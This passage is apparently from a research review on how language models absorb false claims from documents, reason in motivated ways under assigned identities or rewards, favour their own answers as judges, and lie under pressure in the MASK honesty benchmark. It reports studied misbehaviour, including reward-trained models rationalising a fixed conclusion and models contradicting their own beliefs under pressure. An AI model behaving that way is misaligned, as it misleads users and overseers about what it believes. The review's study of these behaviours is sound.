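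Models were less likely to adopt an answer the further it was from the truth. For example, GPT-4o accepted a document that gave the maximum daily dose of a drug for agitation as 45 mg instead of the correct 30 mg, but not one that gave 300 mg. This tendency helps against blatant errors but does little against the errors a careless or dishonest writer is likely to produce.

Models also switched to the document's answer less often when they were more confident in their first answer, as measured by its token probability. The effect was modest, with switching falling by 1 to 4.5 percentage points for each 10-point rise in that probability, depending on the subject. Wu and colleagues then used token probabilities to choose between the answers a model gave with and without the document, keeping the one whose probability ranked higher. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the disputed questions from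 62% to 75%, though the model also kept its own wrong answer more often when the document was correct.

Following documents is often sensible. GPT-4o answered 47% of the questions correctly by itself and 94% with a correct document. Even if every false document made it answer incorrectly, it would get more answers right by following every document than by ignoring them all, as long as more than half of the documents were correct. Wu and colleagues made false documents far more common than they would be in ordinary use, so a model that trusted documents to a reasonable degree would look gullible on this test.

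The wording of the prompt also matters. The standard prompt told models to use the supplied text to answer, so some of them may have been following instructions instead of changing their beliefs. A looser prompt that invited GPT-4 to use its own judgement reduced its reliance on the document. In one comparison, adding four related documents reduced how often GPT-4o adopted the false answer from 58% to 38%, while its use of correct documents fell only from 90% to 87%.

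The percentages in the table aren't reliable estimates for today's search tools, because all six models are old and none of them chose its own pages. An assistant that runs several searches can compare sources, but it may also find the same error copied across many sites.

### Repeating a source and believing it

A model that gives a document's answer may only be reporting what it read. Sutradhar and Roger separated reporting from belief by checking whether the model named its source. They put false claims in the prompt of an ordinary Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. On one set of 80 claims, 30% of the model's answers agreed with the claim, but only 8% of its answers did so without mentioning that the claim came from the prompt.

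They then tried to make the second route work more like the first by training the model on documents about many false claims, with each claim in a marked part of the prompt before its document. On simple questions about new claims, the share of answers that treated the claim as the model's own knowledge rose from 9% before training to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after 10,000. When a user pushed back, however, the model gave up these claims more readily than models trained on documents about a single claim.

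Sutradhar and Roger also examined the model's activations with the technique Anthropic used to list the words a model is disposed to say. When the original model processed text asserting a false claim from its prompt, words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in its activations, but they hardly appeared in the trained model's. This is some evidence that the training changed more than the model's outward behavior. A later version of the training weakens that evidence because it rewarded the model for never mentioning the prompt. The researchers acknowledge that such a reward could teach a model to hide where a claim came from without strengthening its belief in the claim.

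### Repetition and correction in people

People tend to judge a statement truer if they have encountered it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In one of the first studies, described in *That's just like, your opinion, man*, Hasher and colleagues had people rate statements such as "Divorce is found only in technically advanced societies" on three occasions, two weeks apart. Participants rated repeated statements as more valid than new ones, whether or not the statements were true. A 2026 review, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, reports the effect in people aged 5 to 80 and for trivia, news headlines, rumours and marketing claims.

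The usual explanation for why repetition makes people believe a statement is that repeated statements are easier to process, and people take that ease as a sign of truth. This habit can be reasonable in everyday life, because people who mostly hear from trustworthy sources will hear true statements more often than false ones.

Repetition makes statements seem truer. According to *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect*, psychologists have commonly assumed that this effect depends on what people know, so they have often tested it with obscure statements. Fazio and colleagues tested the assumption in 2015. *A Simple Method for Comparing Complex Models*, which reanalysed data from 39 of their participants, describes the design. People judged 176 statements, of which half were true, half stated or contradicted facts they were likely to know, and half were repeated from an earlier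 phase. Participants tended to judge statements by how easy they were to process, even when they had the relevant knowledge. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* found that repetition also increased belief in claims that went against people's own position.

The closest test on models is by Xu, Lin and colleagues, who found that repeating a falsehood without argument swayed weaker models but hardly affected GPT-4. However, those models faced a user insisting on the falsehood, while people in the repetition studies usually see the statements as part of a quiz or some other innocent task. Training a model on thousands of documents also differs from having a person read a sentence twice. *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* reports that the effect disappears when people concentrate on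 accuracy, whereas telling Slocum and colleagues' models to scrutinise their beliefs made little difference. This contrast doesn't show that people are better critics, because someone who had read 40,000 articles giving the same wrong baking temperature would probably go on believing it too.

Two other effects found in people are only analogies for what happens in models. Elizabeth Loftus showed that misleading questions can alter what people remember of an event. When a model reads a false document, what it learned in training stays intact, and the model relies on it again once the document is gone. Johnson and Seifert found in 1994 that falsehoods continue to influence people's reasoning after a correction. The models that believed plausible claims from documents labelled as false seem similar, but they were warned before seeing the claims rather than corrected afterwards. A closer test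 would be to train a model on a false claim, then on its correction, and check whether the claim still affected the model's estimates and plans.

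## Whether goals and identities distort what a model concludes

A model can reach a false conclusion without reading anything false if its reasoning favours one answer from the start. People often reason this way about politics. In studies from 2023 to 2026, models without an assigned identity did not reproduce the human pattern. But models' conclusions often shifted when researchers gave them an identity, told them an answer was their own, or rewarded them for a particular choice. Researchers disagree about whether anything like a motive causes these shifts.

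### How to detect motivated reasoning

Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence differently depending on which conclusion one favours. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) uses the account in a 1990 review by the psychologist Ziva Kunda. Someone with an accuracy goal wants the right answer, whatever it is, while someone with a directional goal wants to reach a particular answer. Motivated reasoning differs from sycophancy because it serves the reasoner's own goal, and from the bias towards believable conclusions because the reasoner wants the conclusion to be true.

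To detect motivated reasoning, researchers hold the evidence fixed, change only which conclusion the respondent favours, and measure how the judgement changes. In a well-known study from 2013, Kahan and colleagues found that people misread a table of numbers when it bore on gun control. Invented figures show how this can happen:

| | Crime fell | Crime rose | Share where crime fell |
|---|---|---|---|
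| 200 cities with a handgun ban | 150 | 50 | 75% |
| 100 cities without a ban | 85 | 15 | 85% |

A hasty reader notices that 150 is the largest number and concludes that the ban worked, although the percentages point the other way. Supporters of gun control like this conclusion and may stop there, while opponents have a reason to check it. If a researcher swaps the labels of the two rows, the arithmetic stays the same, but now the hasty reading pleases the opponents. The distortion in each group is then:

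distortion = accuracy when the right answer is welcome − accuracy when it is unwelcome

If supporters read the table correctly 70% of the time when it favours the ban and 45% of the time when it doesn't, their distortion is 25 points. Someone who is bad at arithmetic but doesn't care about guns would make as many mistakes with either version, so their distortion would be about zero.

Researchers can't randomly assign people to political parties, so a difference between parties may partly reflect what their members already knew. Giving the same model each identity in turn avoids this problem. But telling a model that it is a conservative also invites it to answer as a conservative would, so a wrong answer may be role-play rather than the model's own conclusion.

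### Models without an assigned identity

Pate and colleagues gave ten models the materials from four American studies of political motivated reasoning, published between 2013 and 2016, which together had 8,558 participants. In one of the original studies, people read about a 2007 energy law. Those who expected to justify their party affiliation moved towards their party's position, while those who expected to justify their opinion did not change significantly.

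Pate and colleagues checked whether a model's average answers varied across the experimental conditions in the same way as people's. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 if both put the conditions in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. The highest value was 0.529, for GPT-4o mini on the energy study. If there were no ties, the model and the people agreed on the order of about 76% of the pairs of conditions. But GPT-4o mini scored −0.258 on another study, and no model showed a strong positive correlation on any study. The researchers conclude that models without an assigned identity do not appear to reason from motives as people do.

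This conclusion has two weaknesses. Many models declined to answer, so only three of the ten supplied enough responses for all four studies, and Claude Haiku 4.5 supplied enough for none. The correlations also measure how closely models resemble people, not how much their conclusions are distorted. A low correlation could mean that a model was unaffected by the pressure to side with a party, or that it reacted differently to the arguments in the materials. The instruction to justify its party affiliation may also have failed to create a motive, because a model without a party has nothing to defend.

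The models didn't show the human bias, but this didn't make them better at forming opinions from arguments. In two of the studies, people rated a policy and the arguments for and against it. Their average support for the policy closely followed their ratings of the arguments, with correlations of 0.788 and 0.904. The correlations were lower for every model, including 0.674 and 0.66 for o3-mini.

### Models with an assigned identity

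Other researchers found that giving a model an identity can bring out the distortion. In *Persona-assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-like Motivated Reasoning* (2025), Dash and colleagues gave models political and other identities and had them judge headlines and evidence. Pate and colleagues also cite work by Cho and colleagues in which an assigned occupation and goal affected how models summarised legal texts.

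Giving a model an identity doesn't always produce the human pattern. Pate and colleagues repeated one of their four studies, on support for fracking and carbon nanotubes, with some of the models playing people who matched the original sample. The models' answers changed but still didn't follow the human results. This is compatible with what Dash and colleagues found, because they asked models to judge evidence, while Pate and colleagues asked how much the models supported a technology. Differences in the models or in the wording of the identities could also explain why the results differ.

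Assigning a model an identity can also lower its accuracy on questions where that identity gives no reason to prefer a wrong answer. *Bias Runs Deep* (2023), which included tests of ChatGPT-3.5, found that models scored 33% lower on average on reasoning tasks when playing a physically disabled person than when playing an able-bodied one. The likely cause is a stereotype about ability. Lower accuracy after assigning an identity is therefore evidence of motivated reasoning only if the errors favour what a person with that identity would like to be true.

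### Whether GPT-4o shows cognitive dissonance

People sometimes change their opinions to fit what they have done. If someone who opposes a policy agrees to write an essay in favour of it, she often comes to like the policy more. The effect is stronger when she believes she chose to write the essay, or appears only then. According to Leon Festinger's 1957 theory of cognitive dissonance, the conflict between her opinion and her action is uncomfortable, and changing the opinion relieves the discomfort.

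*Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025) tested whether writing an essay for or against a person changes how GPT-4o later rates that person. The model wrote a positive or negative essay about Vladimir Putin, or an unrelated essay about the normal distribution. It was then told to ignore the essay and give its true perceptions of Putin on four seven-point scales. It rated his overall leadership 1.5 points higher after a positive essay than after a negative one, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are or even more so* (2025). The result also held for essays about Xi Jinping and Abdel Fattah El-Sisi.

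A second study used 900 conversations. In half of them, the researchers ordered the model to write a particular essay. In the other half, they told it that it could choose freely but that one kind of essay would be more useful to them. The table gives the average rating of Putin in standard deviations from the overall mean.

| Essay | Ordered | "Free" choice |
|---|---|---|
| Positive about Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
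| Unrelated | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Negative about Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |
| Gap between positive and negative | 1.76 | 2.32 |

Offering the model a choice widened the gap by about a third. Lehr and colleagues had Claude 3.5 rate the essays, and differences in quality did not explain the increase. But three-quarters of the gap was present even without a choice, whereas people who are told what to write usually change their opinions little. The researchers accept that part of the shift may occur because a model tends to continue in the tone of the preceding text. They interpret the extra effect of choice as a functional counterpart of the human sense of self, most likely an imitation of human characteristics, and say that it does not indicate consciousness.

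They also describe the effects as larger than those found in people, but this comparison is hard to interpret. The usual measure of effect size divides the change by the spread of answers within each group. Answers from repeated runs of one model probably vary less than answers from different people, so the same change in points would produce a larger effect size for the model.

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, repeated the first study but sometimes gave the model an essay it had not written. The ratings still moved in the direction of the essay, although the model had done nothing that could conflict with its opinion. The result was the same in the chat interface, through OpenAI's programming interface and with the whole exchange in a single message. They argue that small changes to a prompt can alter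 a model's output in many surprising ways, and that there is no evidence that the effect of offering a choice is different.

In *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr and colleagues said that they had claimed only that GPT-4o mimics human dissonance, and that new data invalidate their critics' evidence. Cummins and colleagues' experiment does undermine dissonance as an explanation of the basic shift, but it did not repeat the comparison between choosing and being ordered, on which the claim about a sense of self depends.

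Cummins and colleagues also go too far in denying that a model meaningfully distinguishes its own text from a user's. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' results on confidence show that apparent authorship can affect a model's judgement, even if it didn't cause the shift about Putin.

A stronger test would add another step that changes the effect in people. In a 1983 study by Steele and Liu, people's opinions changed much less, or not at all, when they had a chance to affirm a value they cared about. If affirming a value also reduced the change in GPT-4o, the tone of the essay would be a less convincing explanation. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) included this step in simulations with model-based agents, which followed decision rules taken from dissonance theory and two rival theories. An agent without such a rule did not change its attitude in any condition, which suggests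 that the researchers' rules caused the change in those simulations.

### Reasons that follow the reward

Training can give a model a tendency that later instructions conflict with. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, studied how a model reasons in this situation, using Meta's small Llama 3 8B:

1. They asked the model for advice on choices such as a guaranteed middling outcome or a gamble, and had it reason in writing before it answered.
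2. They rewarded one copy for recommending the safe option and another for recommending the risky one. The reward depended on the recommendation and the format of the response, not on the quality of the reasons.
3. After each of ten rounds of training, they gave the model written principles that asked for the opposite choice.
4. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite read the model's reasoning and scored it from 1, for genuine, to 5, for fully motivated.

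Both copies increasingly ignored the principles while giving reasons why their trained choice satisfied those principles. The same happened with choices between a smaller payment now and a larger one later. One model, told to favour long-term benefit, recommended the immediate payment and added that the user might not need the larger one in a year. A model that Howe and Carroll had rewarded for complying with harmful requests argued that a racist essay would benefit society by making people angry enough to oppose racism.

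These arguments could also mislead other models. A small model sometimes approved a violation after reading the reasoning, even though it had caught the same violation when it saw only the answer.

Howe and Carroll distinguish motivated reasoning from unfaithful reasoning, which misdescribes how the model reached its answer. Motivated reasoning may describe the process accurately, if the model was in fact looking for reasons to support a fixed conclusion. A model's written reasoning can therefore be faithful even if the model didn't weigh the evidence fairly.

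Howe and Carroll tested only one small model and ran each experiment once, with about 60 test questions. One of them rated 50 of the responses by hand and came within a point of Gemini's score on 46. The researchers also asked the model for its preferred answer before it considered the principles, which makes rationalisation easier. When they told it simply to follow the principles, it did so more often, but in most settings it still followed them less as training went on. The questions were about what someone should do, so the results don't show that a reward can make a model misread a table of facts.

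### Judging its own answers

Developers often use models to grade other models' answers, and several studies have found that these judges favour their own answers. This could be a form of motivated reasoning, but a judge may be right to prefer its own answer if it is the better model. Even when its own answer is wrong, a judge may choose that answer because the question is hard and it can't tell which answer is right.

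*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) separates uncertainty from self-preference by replacing the judge's wrong answer with a wrong answer from a different model. If a judge prefers its own wrong answer to a right one 40% of the time, and the other model's wrong answer 36% of the time, only the 4-point difference could come from favouring itself. When the researchers applied this comparison to four well-known studies, uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference those studies had measured. Half of the reported effects were no longer statistically significant, though some evidence of bias remained.

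Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had models judge selections instead of written answers, because writing style can reveal an answer's author. When the judges didn't know who had made a selection, their self-preference disappeared. But they scored a selection higher when it was labelled as their own and lower when it was labelled as another's, regardless of who had made it.

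This experiment comes close to the ideal test because only the label on the material changed. It shows that models can favour an answer without playing a political character, but it doesn't show why. A model may have learned from human writing that people defend their own work, or from its training as an assistant that the answers in its own turns are usually right.

### False beliefs and false statements

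In all these experiments, a biased answer could come from distorted judgement, or it could be a statement the model would contradict if asked another way. People, too, may repeat a party's claim without believing it. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates these two cases by measuring honesty apart from accuracy.

Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a claim with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. (It was 11.4%.) The researchers ask the model about the claim three times in a neutral way, and for yes-or-no claims they add two indirect questions. If the answers agree, they count as the model's belief. A separate prompt puts the model under pressure to say something false, for example in a press statement. Another model extracts the claim from each response, and a program compares them:

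| Neutral answer | Answer under pressure | Accurate belief? | Honest statement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5% | Above 5% | Yes | Yes |
| Above 5% | Below 5% | Yes | No |
| Below 5% | Below 5% | No | Yes |
| Below 5% | Above 5% | No | No |

An ordinary test of factual accuracy would mark the third response wrong and the fourth right, although only the third model said what it believed. The prompts don't offer supposed new evidence, which could give the model a reason to change its mind. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the test's six kinds of pressure, including pressure to continue a draft that contains falsehoods and to stand by an earlier false statement.

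Among ten prominent models, the share of examples in which a model contradicted its neutral answer under pressure ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2, with GPT-4o at 44.5%. These models all date from early 2025 or before, so the figures don't describe the models of late 2026. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs (rank correlation 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60).

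The honesty score doesn't count evading the question as lying, so a model that refused every request would get a perfect score. Ren and colleagues therefore also report how often models stated their belief openly. No model did so in more than 46% of cases.

A contradiction might also mean that the pressure changed the model's belief for the length of that conversation. To check, the researchers removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether its earlier statement had been true. Its replies matched the test's result in 83.6% of cases, which suggests that the correct information usually remained available to the model. A sceptic about machine belief could still describe the false statement as text written for a character.

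The same method would improve the studies of assigned identities. After a model playing a gun-control supporter misreads a table, the researcher could tell it to stop playing the character and ask again what the table shows. If the model then read the table correctly, the error would have been part of playing the role. If it kept defending the error, the identity would have affected its judgement even after the role ended.

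### Motives or imitation

When a motive biases a person's reasoning, the person wants a conclusion to be true and may feel uncomfortable when evidence goes against it. That wish usually existed before the experiment. A model might instead write biased reasoning because it learned from text by people who reasoned that way. Both explanations can fit a single biased answer, but they lead to different predictions about what happens when researchers change the circumstances.

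| Change | If the model has a motive of its own | If the model imitates people | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the identity | Distortion remains, towards whatever the model favours | Political distortion disappears or weakens | Pate and colleagues found no human-like pattern, but Chae and colleagues found that a "self" label still matters |
| Raise the stakes | Distortion grows when more depends on the answer for the model | Distortion changes only if the text describes stakes that would sway a person | No direct test in these studies |
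| Reverse the reward in training | Distortion reverses too | Distortion keeps the direction common in human writing | Howe and Carroll found rationalisation in both directions |

The results on identity favour the explanation that political bias in models is imitation. A party's committed supporters stay committed when nobody mentions their allegiance, but a model seems to need to be told which part to play. Even then, it may imitate poorly. *MotiveBench* (Yong, Lian and colleagues, 2025) tested seven families of models on 600 questions about human motives. Even the best did worse than people, and tended to expect people to be more rational and idealistic than they are. A model that makes this mistake might not write like a partisan unless told to.

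The effect of stakes is harder to test, because a reward promised in a prompt may not motivate a model. The closest evidence comes from Ren and colleagues, who had models choose between many pairs of outcomes and calculated how strongly each model preferred honest actions to dishonest ones. Models with a stronger preference for honesty lied less often under pressure, with a correlation of about −0.52 or stronger, depending on how the researchers treated inconsistent beliefs. We would expect this pattern if the lying were motivated, but training a model to write like an honest person could also produce both the preference and the lower rate of lying. The researchers also did not vary the stakes for any one model.

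Howe and Carroll's experiment is the best evidence for something like a motive, because the reward determined which conclusion the model defended. The model could still have learned the arguments from human writing, since people have argued for both caution and risk. The two copies of the model also received different principles, so giving both the same ones would make a cleaner comparison.

To best separate the two explanations, researchers would train a model with rewards for a conclusion that no group of people cares about, such as recommending whichever product has the longer name. They would then show the model tables of test results in which that product is sometimes better and sometimes worse. If the model misread the tables in favour of the longer-named product, it couldn't be copying people who prefer long names. The researchers would also ask another copy of the trained model, in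 neutral terms, what the same tables show. Its answer would reveal whether the reward had distorted the model's reading of the evidence or only its recommendation.
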